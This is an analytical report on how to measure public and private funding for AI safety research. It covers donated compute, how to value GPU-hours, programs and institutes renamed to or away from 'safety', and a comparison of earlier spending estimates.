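The National AI Research Resource pilot gives US researchers compute, models and data from public agencies, companies and nonprofits. NSF and the Department of Energy opened its first call for proposals in January 2024. According to a San Diego Supercomputer Center announcement (Dillon, 2024), the call was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but its list of research goals was not exhaustive.

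The 35 projects in the first round covered varied topics. SDSC (2024) mentions work on privacy and on the safety and security of language models, while *NSF-led National AI Research Resource Pilot awards first round access* (Singer, 2024) also mentions deepfake detection and medical diagnosis. An analyst who counted all 35 because of the call's title would probably include some projects that don't meet even the broad definition.

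The NAIRR pilot soon moved away from its safety theme. *NAIRR Program*, from the ALCF, a supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory, describes a call that opened in May 2024 to any project related to advancing AI research. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* lists AI methods for scientific discovery and open-source foundation models among the call's focus areas.

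The pilot's cost is difficult to estimate. In its fiscal 2026 request, NSF said it would continue to support the pilot but gave no separate figure. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* says that 27 of the first projects would use computers funded by NSF. If the projects were of similar size, public money therefore paid for most of the first round's compute, through earlier awards for the machines.

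### UK public compute and the share for safety

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of public supercomputers that researchers and companies can use for free. The science secretary announced the investment on the first day of the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder. But most of the compute was never reserved for safety research. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, puts the first phase at £250 million and reports that 43 universities used it for 414 projects.

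The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), guarantees the AI Security Institute dedicated access to AIRR and lets it decide how to use its allocation. The passage on this guarantee doesn't give a percentage or number of hours. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Isambard-AI, the larger of the two original machines, has about 5,448 chips. If they ran continuously, they would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, so each 1% reserved for the institute would be about 477,000 GPU-hours.

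Some of that time probably goes to routine testing, since the institute's planned uses include evaluating and red-teaming models. The institute has also used the machine for research. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* mentions a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.

Safety researchers can also apply for AIRR time through general calls. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of the machine's yearly maximum. Its listed priorities were scientific areas such as fusion energy and medical research, and did not include safety. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a smaller route, which offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours per project and whose example topics include resistance to adversarial attacks and ways to reduce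 bias. To count all the safety hours, an analyst would need a list of projects with the hours each one used, and would then classify the projects the same way as grants.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on aligning and controlling advanced AI, so most of it should meet even the narrow definition. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round supported 60 projects, and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

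Grantees could also receive in-kind support. At the launch, the UK government offered up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic was also providing compute. The institute offers API credits, which prepay for use of a company's models, and advice from its alignment researchers.

The 60 projects probably need very different amounts of compute, so dividing the credits equally among them would give a poor estimate of each project's support. A Stanford team plans to test a more predictable method of training AI models at "meaningful scale". Another team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and much of that work may be theoretical.

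The £27 million isn't an annual figure. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said in February that a second round would open in the summer. The project's website later said the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

### Four values for the same hours

Suppose a safety team receives 100,000 GPU-hours. An analyst could value them at a cloud company's list price, the price the team would pay after discounts, the provider's cost, or the additional cash the government spends.

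This example uses an assumed list price of £3.00 per chip-hour, a discounted price of £2.00, and running costs of £0.30 for things like electricity and staff. The provider's cost also includes a share of the machine's purchase price, which we can estimate from AIRR's first phase. Its two machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, had about 6,472 chips in total. If they last five years and are busy 80% of the time, they will supply about 227 million chip-hours. Dividing £250 million by 227 million gives £1.10 per chip-hour, and adding running costs brings the provider's total cost to £1.40.

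| Method | £ per GPU-hour | On a public machine | As company credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | 3.00 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Price the team would really pay | 2.00 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Provider's cost | 1.40 | £140,000 | £140,000 |
| Government's additional cash cost | 0.30 or 0 | £30,000 | £0 |

The £1.10 is a rough estimate. It is based on the assumptions that the two machines' chips cost the same, although they come from different manufacturers, and that the whole £250 million was spent on buying the machines. If the machines lasted three years instead of five, the purchase cost would rise to £1.84 an hour. The table is also based on the assumption that the company's costs are the same as the public machine's.

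List prices are easy to check, but they overstate the value of donated compute to anyone who could get a discount. Even the discounted price may overstate it. If a team given compute with a discounted price of £200,000 had received the cash instead, it might have spent half on compute and half on another researcher, in which case the donated compute is worth less to it than £200,000.

The additional cash cost is the right measure if the machine would otherwise have stood idle. It is too low when the machine is full, because each hour given to a safety project is taken from another user. Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund, reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (June 2026) that startups had requested more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. That is about 1.4 years of Isambard-AI's maximum output. Salmon reports that AIRR could meet demand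 during its first phase but now shows signs of strain.

The provider's cost is usually the best way to value donated compute on publicly owned machines when measuring how much a government devotes to safety research. It includes both purchase and running costs, and it doesn't depend on cloud companies' prices.

A published value is hard to interpret if readers don't know whether it is based on list price or the provider's cost. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* put the startups' original share of AIRR at around £20 million a year. That would cover 6.7 million GPU-hours at the example's list price, or 14.3 million at the provider's cost.

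UK officials may already have an hourly price for donated compute that analysts could use. Subsidy rules limit the share of a company's project costs that the compute can cover. For example, a large company doing industrial research can receive up to 50% of its costs through UKRI's smaller route. Officials can't check that limit without pricing the hours. Academic applicants don't have to provide their project costs, but an analyst could apply the same hourly price to their awards.

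### Separating public support from company support

Company credits aren't public money, even when a government program distributes them. The announcements don't break down the Alignment Project's £27 million into public and private money, but subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves at most £21.4 million of public money. If the total also includes the full £5 million of AWS credits, the maximum falls to £16.4 million. The public amount is probably lower still, because other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences.

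Canadian and Australian government institutes contributed to the public part of the Alignment Project's total, alongside the UK. UKRI is another backer, so adding its research budget to that total could count some money twice.

Company support can also be much larger than the public program alongside it. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged compute valued at $250 million over five years for UK research on AI safety and security, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025, which is less than the average of $50 million a year that Nvidia pledged.

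EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the support as computing capacity provided by UK cloud companies rather than grant payments. If Nvidia pays those companies, their invoices would show Nvidia's cost. If the $250 million is based on list prices and the example's prices apply, providing the compute would cost about $117 million.

Public and private amounts can also appear in the same announcement. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports £621 million of itemized allocations and up to £200 million in resources from OpenAI and Anthropic for a biosecurity lab. If the £621 million doesn't include the companies' resources, adding them could raise the total by almost a third with no additional public money.

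### Unused credits

An offer of "up to £5 million" in credits is a maximum, so the amount used may be much lower. The best figure is the number of GPU-hours the project used, which providers should have in their logs. If a team receives 10,000 GPU-hours and uses 6,000 before the rest expire, the tally should include 6,000.

An initial allocation can also understate the compute a project receives. Under UKRI's smaller route, projects must use their hours within three months, but a team that has used more than 90% of them can request another 50%. A 10,000-hour award could therefore grow to 15,000 hours.

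If only the allocation is available, the analyst can report it as an allocation rather than as spending. Reserved time is an exception. If a provider holds a set of chips for one project for three months, the reservation has a cost even when the chips sit idle, because nobody else can use them.

### Model access, data and staff time

Companies publish what they charge for using their models through an API, so API credits have a known price. Access to an unreleased model and permission to inspect a model's internal workings have no market price. The AI Security Institute says its staff have priority access to leading models, but nobody sells the same access.

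An analyst could roughly estimate the value of early access from the price of the company's closest public model. That price would cover the computing but leave out the benefit of being able to find a problem before release. The analyst could also ask the company what it spent on compute and staff time to provide the access. Without that information, it is better to leave the monetary column blank and record which models the researchers could use, how many people had access and for how long.

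Datasets are expensive to create but cheap to copy. The UK government, for example, put £8 million into OpenBind, a project to build an open dataset for drug discovery. If it funded an open dataset of AI failures in the same way, the tally should count the creation cost once and add nothing for each download.

Staff time can be valued at salary plus overheads. If a government researcher spends 100 hours advising a grantee at a full cost of £60 an hour, the support is worth £6,000. But the researcher's salary is already part of the institute's budget, so adding the £6,000 to a tally that includes all of the institute's research would count it twice.

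### Counting a machine only once

When a government buys a supercomputer and then gives away time on it, counting both the purchase and the full value of the hours would count the purchase twice. In the example, £110,000 of the £140,000 cost comes from the purchase, so a tally that already includes the machine should add only the £30,000 of running costs.

If a safety tally leaves out a general-purpose machine, as it usually will, the analyst can add the full £140,000. Alternatively, the analyst can start from the purchase price. If safety projects used 5% of the hours on AIRR's first-phase machines, their share of the £250 million would be £12.5 million, or £2.5 million a year over five years, plus running costs. Either method works, but the analyst should use only one.

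### Reporting cash and in-kind support

A tally should report cash and in-kind support separately, and divide each into public and private contributions. It should give compute in GPU-hours, with the type of chip, before giving a monetary value. The chip type matters because an hour on a new chip can do much more work than an hour on an old one. Monetary value alone could make steady support look like a cut when prices fall. Salmon describes a consultancy's study of UK demand that uses Nvidia's H100 as a common unit to account for differences between chips.

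The best argument for adding donated compute to cash funding is that researchers can often use either for the same work. Suppose one government gives a team £200,000 to rent 100,000 GPU-hours, while another gives a similar team the same hours on a public machine. A cash-only total would include £200,000 from the first government and nothing from the second. It would also show a large cut if the first government bought its own machine and stopped paying cloud bills, even if the research continued unchanged.

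That is a good reason to publish a combined figure as well, as long as it includes only public support and values compute at the provider's cost. The second government's total would then be £140,000, still lower than the first government's because in this example it supplies the same compute more cheaply.

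## Programs renamed as safety, and safety programs renamed as something else

Relabelling means giving existing work a new label without a matching change in the research. An agency might retitle a program, or an applicant might describe an old project in the words a funder is looking for. Because analysts find many awards by their wording, either kind of relabelling can change the total counted as AI safety research while the research stays the same.

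Suppose a team has a grant to make road-sign recognition more accurate. When a call for "robust AI" opens, the team proposes the same experiments on the same data and adds that better accuracy in the rain makes the system robust. That claim may be true, but the government would be paying for research it already funded. No one appears to have measured how common this is among AI safety grants. NSF probably had such proposals in mind when it excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy.

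### Three kinds of change

A program may get only a new name, a new name and different work, or new money. The table applies each change to a hypothetical $10 million program and divides the program's money according to how much of its work is on safety.

| What happens | Budget, $ million | Safety share | Safety spending, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| New name only | 10 | 20% | 2 |
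| New name and changed work | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| New name, changed work and new money | 15 | 60% | 9 |

An analyst who counted programs by title would record $0 before the change and $10 million or $15 million after it, whichever kind of change it was.

Analysts also need to check where new money came from. If the agency took the extra $5 million from another safety program, the government's total safety spending may not have increased, even though this program's budget did.

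### "Trustworthy" in the title of a general report

The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) has the subtitle "Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Research and Development". The previous edition, for 2016 to 2019, did not have "Trustworthy" in its title. Both reports survey federal AI research in general. *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities* (Petersen, 2026) gives the fiscal 2024 request for that research as $3.1 billion, including about $1.9 billion for work mainly about AI and $1.2 billion for AI research within other computing categories.

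The 2024 report includes software that flew an F-16 fighter, AI for designing and certifying nuclear warheads, and a program that sorts crime tips sent to the FBI. It also includes forecasts of rip currents, which protect swimmers but don't make AI systems safer.

Safety and security is one of the report's nine strategies. A table marks which of 21 agencies and offices contribute to each strategy, and 11 are marked for safety and security. A mark means only "some level of effort", so the marks can't be used to estimate spending.

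The safety heading isn't a reliable filter either. The projects under it include a tool that uses AI to spot video other people have manipulated. The Department of Homeland Security's research on adversarial attacks and model drift (a model getting worse as its data changes) appears instead under the strategy for fundamental and responsible research.

The report attributes the growth in all this funding to a commitment to "safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI", so a hurried reader could take the $3.1 billion as spending on trustworthy AI. In the Federation of American Scientists' sample of NSF computing awards, trustworthy AI's share was 10 to 15%. If that held across the government, trustworthy AI would account for $310 million to $465 million, and a reader relying on the title would overestimate it by a factor of seven to ten. The true share could be quite different at agencies that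 build weapons or forecast the weather.

Most of the work seems to have changed only in name. The National Science and Technology Council points to "noteworthy continuity" in federal AI research strategy across several administrations.

### Institutes that dropped "safety"

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team to study criminal misuse. Most of these changes affected work that is borderline or excluded under the narrow definition of AI safety.

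Five months after the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the institute launched the Alignment Project, one of the clearest cases of new public money for narrow safety research. A search for "AI Safety Institute" would show UK spending stopping just before that launch.

The US institute followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This renaming came with a larger change in stated aims. In 2024, the National Science and Technology Council described the institute as supporting safe and trustworthy AI, with a consortium of more than 200 members. NIST's 2026 priorities for the center include the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China. This suggests that the center's work has changed too, although a list of priorities doesn't show how staff spend their time. The center's planned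 budget for fiscal 2027 is larger, but probably only part of the increase will pay for safety research.

Governments also renamed the group through which these institutes cooperate. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The Singapore institute has run tests with partners in Japan, Canada and South Korea, and calls them all AI safety institutes. An international count by name would include those four but leave out the UK and US bodies, even where all of them took part in the same joint exercise.

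### Two descriptions of the same US budget figures

The US category for AI research is an unusually clear example because the same set of figures has two official descriptions. NITRD published the definition that agencies used to compile their figures for the fiscal 2026 budget. In May 2026, the National Science and Technology Council published those figures with a rewritten description of the category. The table shows which terms appear in each description.

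| Term | Definition used to compile the figures | Description published with them |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Yes | No |
| Ethical | Yes | No |
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Security | Yes | Yes |
| Robust | No | Yes |
| Interpretability | No | Yes |
| Controllability | No | Yes |

A keyword search for "safety" or "responsible" would match only the first text, and a search for "interpretability" only the second. Agencies did not reclassify their research between the two texts, so only the name changed. The comparison is a little unfair to the older text, which is a single sentence, because the new one runs to more than a page and has more room for technical terms.

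The heading "AI security and resilience" replaced the phrase "ensuring safety and security". The change would remove little of what a middle definition counts as AI safety, because the new heading still covers interpretability and control. It might remove more of what a broad definition counts, because the old phrase's definition included ethical, legal and societal questions as a separate topic. The closest replacements for that topic are passages about protecting free speech and American values and about reducing the risks of AI technology.

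The new text also drops "trustworthiness" from the description of cyber security research, and "trust" and "transparency" from the category for new kinds of high-capability computing. If agencies compile later budgets under the new wording, some may leave out research they used to report, and the figures themselves would change. To interpret a drop in a later year, a reader would therefore need to know which description the agencies used.

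### "Super Intelligence" as the official word for AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley summarizes it in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The order covers new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing grants and contracts keep their wording unless an agency changes them.

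The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology as the old one. But it also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a narrower or wider definition, the pool of awards that count as AI research could change.

Federal agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes an Energy Department notice about awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science. Half of the 12 Office of Science projects it lists have "AI" in their names. A State Department page introduces one of its programs with the new term and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", so state and federal grants for the same research may soon have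 different labels.

The new term can make a count of safety awards too low or too high. The OECD's method started by finding AI projects, and a search using only the old terms would miss some new projects, including safety awards. A narrower search for safety research might well include "superintelligence", because researchers use that word for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. That search could now pick up a grant for forecasting lightning. The broad total could fall and the narrow one rise in the same year, even if the research hadn't changed.

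In its summary, Wiley expects the term to spread to solicitations. Applicants tend to borrow a solicitation's language, so the term will probably appear in award abstracts too.

### What a change of wording does to a trend

Suppose a government makes 100 safety awards a year, worth $500,000 each. In the first year, 80 of the abstracts contain a term on the analyst's keyword list, such as "safety" or "trustworthy". Agencies then change their vocabulary, and in the second year only 40 abstracts contain a listed term. The keyword total drops from $40 million to $20 million, although the government spent $50 million in both years.

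Using the same list in both years keeps the rule constant, but recall has halved from 80% to 40%. An analyst who measures recall separately for each year can correct for this by dividing each year's total by its recall. Assuming no false matches, $40 million divided by 0.8 and $20 million divided by 0.4 both give $50 million.

Adding the new words to the list takes less work but is less reliable. "Security" and "resilience" would recover some of the missing awards but also pull in a lot of research on computer networks and power grids. The analyst would also have to estimate precision again.

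### Five tests for a renamed program

Records of money and people can often settle the matter before anyone reads an abstract, so it makes sense to start with them.

1. Trace the budget line back. Find the account and program that paid for the work under its old name, and see whether the amount carried on. If the line seems to begin on the day of the renaming, look for another line that ended at about the same time.
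2. Match award numbers and investigators across the change. If 18 of a program's 20 current awards began before the renaming, the new heading can't explain why the agency chose them. A new award number with the same team and a similar title may be a renewal.
3. Compare the old call for proposals with the new one, paying most attention to exclusions and review criteria. A new rule against projects that only improve accuracy would change what the program funds. An extra "trustworthy" in the opening paragraph might not.
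4. Compare abstracts from before and after. Remove the dates and program names first, then shuffle the abstracts, so that the heading can't influence the readers.
5. Look for new staff or money, such as extra posts or a larger appropriation, and check whether another program shrank by the same amount.

The fourth test needs a fair number of awards. If readers find safety research in 10 of 50 older abstracts and 25 of 50 newer ones, the share has risen by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 48. With the same shares but only ten abstracts from each period, the interval would include zero.

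An analyst can also easily run the tests too early. If a program makes the same number of four-year awards each year, only a quarter of the awards active in the first year after a renaming were chosen under the new call. A real change of direction would then look like a change of name only, so the analyst should repeat the comparison two or three years later.

The second and fourth tests matter most when applicants relabel their work. The analyst can compare a team's new abstract with the one for its previous award, looking for different experiments, different measures of success or a new collaborator with safety expertise. Abstracts are short, so a close match is a reason to ask for the full proposal rather than proof that nothing changed.

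### Singapore's institute under the five tests

On May 22, 2024, Singapore made an existing research center at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) its AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

The funding dates from well before that. The Edge Markets reported a government pledge, apparently from July 2021, of S$50 million over five years for "digital trust capabilities". In June 2022, IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) announced the Digital Trust Centre with S$50 million from the same two funders, IMDA (the government's digital development agency) and the National Research Foundation. The Digital Trust Centre still describes its funding as a $50 million grant that started on October 1, 2022. This is almost certainly one sum announced more than once, so adding up the pledge, the launch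 and the designation would give an inflated total of S$150 million.

The center's website also features three doctoral students with scholarships for 2022 to 2026, so their research began before the designation and continued through it. One describes work on privacy in trusted AI, which the middle definition excludes. Three students chosen for a website are weak evidence about the whole center, and a list of its awards with start dates would be much better.

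The third test can be applied to the center's mandate instead of its funding calls. At the launch, EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, said the center would focus on trusted data sharing, computation and digital identity. IMDA also mentioned technology for verifying and explaining how AI systems perform, so the plan included some AI safety work by the middle definition from the start. The center had four tasks: funding research, helping turn it into products, giving companies a place to try out data-sharing technology, and training 100 specialists. Its website lists the same four tasks today. The main change in how the center is described is that "trust technologies" now include AI safety.

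The designation did add a research agenda. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists the new areas as testing and evaluation, safe model design and deployment, content assurance (reducing the risks of AI-generated content), and governance.

Some evidence suggests that new work followed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes a joint test with South Korea on whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks, and another with Canada on whether language models judge answers consistently across languages. It also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI. None of this resembles the data-sharing and identity research that dominated the launch. To apply the fourth test properly, an analyst would need to classify a sample of the center's projects from before and after May 2024.

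The fifth test shows no new grant, since the institute reports the same $50 million in funding. The institute may have gained staff time, though. IMDA sets policy for the institute, represents it abroad and shares the technical work, and the salaries of IMDA's employees may come from outside the grant.

On this evidence, Singapore's designation gave the center a new name and changed some of its work, but there is no clear sign of new money. Spread evenly over five years, the grant comes to S$10 million a year. If, hypothetically, safety research rose from 20% to 40% of the center's work, a tally should show safety funding rising from S$2 million to S$4 million a year. A count based on the center's name would show it rising from zero to S$10 million.

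### The case for relabelling

Renaming a program can change its later work. Having "safety" in the title gives officials a reason to write stricter calls for proposals and researchers who care about the subject a reason to apply. Singapore's center seems to have moved toward safety work after it took on the safety role.

The Department of Veterans Affairs is a more specific example. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the department published a framework for trustworthy AI in 2023 and made it one of the criteria for judging entries in an AI competition. It also tested an extra review step for research proposals, and a study by its own researchers found that the step caught proposals with too little protection against risk. The department was evaluating its own work, but a label attached to a review step can at least lead to a project being stopped or changed, whereas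 the word "Trustworthy" on the cover of a government-wide report has no such mechanism.

Relabelling can also make existing safety work visible. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, one of NSF's largest programs, is not specifically about AI, but it has funded research on making AI systems less likely to hallucinate (present false statements as fact). An analyst who looked only at AI programs would miss those awards. An agency that gathers such projects under a safety heading is correcting an undercount, so calling the change inflation would be unfair.

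Dropping the word "safety" may protect research in the same way. Officials who expect a government to cut anything with that label could continue interpretability work by calling it security. Outsiders can rarely tell whether that was the motive, but the May 2026 description of the US category shows that the work can remain in an official category under the new term.

Relabelling is much less objectionable if the agency also revises its past figures, as NIH did for two earlier years when it changed its counting method. Any remaining growth in the figures would then have to come from new money or changes in the funded work.

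## Published spending estimates and what they counted

Most published totals for AI safety funding cover private donors and include little or no government money. The estimates that cover governments usually count whole institutes or all AI research.

### Early tallies

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by Sebastian Farquhar, added up the budgets of organizations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The total rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called this a very loose guess.

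Farquhar applied a narrow definition to organizations instead of projects. He left out computer scientists who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, so his tally would have missed most government-funded research on those subjects. For organizations that worked only partly on safety, he estimated the safety share from their mix of projects.

Farquhar also tried to count money when the work took place, not when a funder announced a grant. He assumed that researchers funded by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, spent 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The tally includes roughly $300,000 for each company researcher, including compute. A researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could therefore add about ten times as much to the tally without doing more research.

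80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates spending at about $40 million for 2019. It counts money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and excludes government money. Most of the estimate comes from Open Philanthropy's grants, averaged over 2017 to 2019 because they are large and often last three years or more. The rest is part of a guessed $30 million a year from smaller donors.

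The same article values the work of about 430 people at $100,000 each, which adds $43 million and brings the AI total to $83 million. It warns that the value per person could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Farquhar estimated what organizations spent, while 80,000 Hours averaged what donors gave, so the two tallies do not show growth from $10.5 million to $40 million in two years.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The newsletter Faster, Please! later described an economics paper that put AI safety spending at $50 million for the same year. The paper's figure may come from the top of Ord's range, but the only evidence is that the amount and year match. If so, the paper left out his lower bound of $10 million.

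### Grants in 2024

A later overview, updated in January 2025, estimates 2024 spending at $111.2 million, based mainly on private funders' grant records and announcements. Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of this. The overview defines AI safety narrowly, as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, and excludes work on fairness, privacy and disinformation.

The estimate's only government item is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, at $10 million. Excluding Open Philanthropy's contribution, public money was about $7.5 million a year, or 7% of the total. Most of the program also falls outside a narrow definition of AI safety research, so using that definition would leave very little public money in the total.

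The overview estimates academic research separately, at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The lower bound includes only academics connected to effective altruism, while the upper bound also includes others. Its best guess is $1 million, near the bottom of the range, because its author believes private donors fund most academic safety groups.

That guess may be reasonable for a narrow definition of AI safety research, but it is far too low for a middle one. The Federation of American Scientists' sample implies about $24 million a year for robustness alone, even if NSF's computing directorate supplied only half of the agency's AI funding.

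### Three totals for 2024

Before the grant data came in, a reader of the overview projected $189 million for 2024. The later total was $111.2 million, $77.8 million lower, although both figures were meant to cover roughly the same kind of work.

| Reason for the difference | Effect on the total, $ million |
|---|---|
| The later total leaves out AI companies' own safety research | −30.0 |
| It leaves out the UK government's AI taskforce | −20.0 |
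| Funders on both lists gave more or less than projected | −41.2 |
| Each list has some small funders that the other lacks | +13.4 |
| Total | −77.8 |

Differences in definition explain at most about $7 million of this gap, or 9%. The projection included $20 million from Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave $19.9 million that year, but only $13.2 million went to AI safety. Coverage and forecasting errors account for nearly all the rest. The largest error was for the Future of Life Institute, which the projection put at $30 million and the later total at $5 million.

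New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* gives a third total for 2024, about $369 million. That figure covers 20 deals in which investors funded companies, including ones that sell tools for evaluating and monitoring AI models.

The $258 million gap between the two totals comes entirely from their different definitions. The overview counts grants and New Market Pitch counts investments, so no transaction appears in both. Adding the totals would cover both kinds of money but still wouldn't measure research spending, because a company can spend an investment on sales staff.

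### Private money in 2025 and 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of private funders, lists amounts for 2025 that add up to roughly $550 million. Some money may be counted more than once, because funders also give to each other. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the total.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s total is about six times the $63.6 million in the 2024 overview, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The *Bulletin* counts public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Other funders on its list also pay for work on AI welfare, policy and biosecurity. Some of the increase is probably real growth and some comes from a wider definition, but the published totals don't separate the two.

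The amounts for 2026 are forecasts, including $1 billion for Coefficient and $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Longview's website total rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the digest doubled that to forecast the full year. A few large gifts made early in the year would make the forecast too high.

Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), an investor's annual report, gives a much lower figure of $133 million for 11 major US safety organizations in 2025. It counts what recipients planned to spend rather than what funders awarded. These can differ because a funder may count a multi-year grant all at once, while the recipient spends it over several years. The figure also wouldn't include grants to universities, individuals and groups outside the United States.

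### Government safety institutes

The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compares announced funding for safety institutes. The United States came last, behind the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore, with at most $10 million. But the comparison uses totals that cover different numbers of years. The Center calls the US amount "middling at best" on an annual basis. It also had to assume that the EU's money would last five years.

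The article's full title refers to AI safety spending, but its count excludes research grants. Including NSF's safety program would at least double the US figure. The ranking might not change, since other governments also fund research outside their institutes.

In August 2026, the personal website veda.ng published another review of the institutes, which attempted to separate pledges from money received. For the UK, it cites an estimate of about £50 million a year and a total budget of £100 million through 2030. Those amounts can't both describe the same spending, because £50 million a year would use up £100 million in two years. The £100 million was probably initial funding, since the government also promised to maintain annual funding until the end of the decade, subject to review.

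The website veda.ng lists about $15 million for the US center in fiscal 2026, based on a think tank's estimate. The figure combines up to $10 million from Congress with a loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. If NIST repays the loan from a later appropriation, a tally that includes both the loan and that appropriation will count the same money twice.

OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) says that Canada's institute "is funded with $50m". The pledge was in Canadian dollars, and veda.ng found no clear public record of how much Canada has spent. If the pledge covered five years, it would average C$10 million a year.

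The EU moved €46.5 million from other uses to set up its AI Office, so counting that sum as new money would overstate the EU's total AI budget. The office also enforces the EU's AI law. Only one of its six units is named for AI safety, and it was hiring about 40 people for enforcement, which is not research.

Some countries have no usable figure for institute spending. Japan has said it will double its institute's budget, but veda.ng found no published amount. South Korea's ₩10.1 trillion for AI in 2026 covers all national AI policy. India budgeted ₹204.6 million for the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of its national program, 0.2% of the program's total, and that figure is an upper limit. These comparisons all omit China's public grants, so they can't give a worldwide total for government spending.

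### Totals for all US AI research

Advocates often compare safety spending with a federal total for AI research. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that total at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and calls it "non-defense". Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* gives the same total but counts $314 million for DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, in it, so the "non-defense" label appears to be wrong.

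The National Science and Technology Council's 2026 report estimates $4.2 billion for the same year, about $880 million more than the $3.3 billion figure. Both figures combine research mainly about AI with AI work in other computing categories, so different definitions probably explain little of the gap. The lower figure looks like the amount the president requested, while the higher one is a later estimate of what agencies had.

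Disagreements like this are common because agencies don't report AI research funding in a standard, timely way. The technology policy group SCSP (2024) found this problem when it reviewed five years of federal funding. Late budgets and temporary spending laws make individual programs especially hard to track.

### Figures with no published calculation

The EA Crux Project, an online wiki, has three pages that estimate government spending on AI safety. *Safety Spending at Scale* gives $100 million to $200 million for 2025, including standards, evaluation and military work. *Expected Value of AI Safety Research* lists $20 million for NSF, $30 million for NIST and $50 million for DARPA, a total of $100 million. *Safety Research & Resources* gives about $10 million for the public sector.

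The figures of $20 million for NSF and $30 million for NIST look like assertions, because they are round numbers with no list of awards or budget lines. The NSF figure could be the two-year total planned for the agency's safety program, or the Federation of American Scientists' yearly estimate for programs on trustworthy AI. The NIST figure matches neither the $10 million maximum for the agency's testing center in 2026 nor the $55 million minimum for all its AI research.

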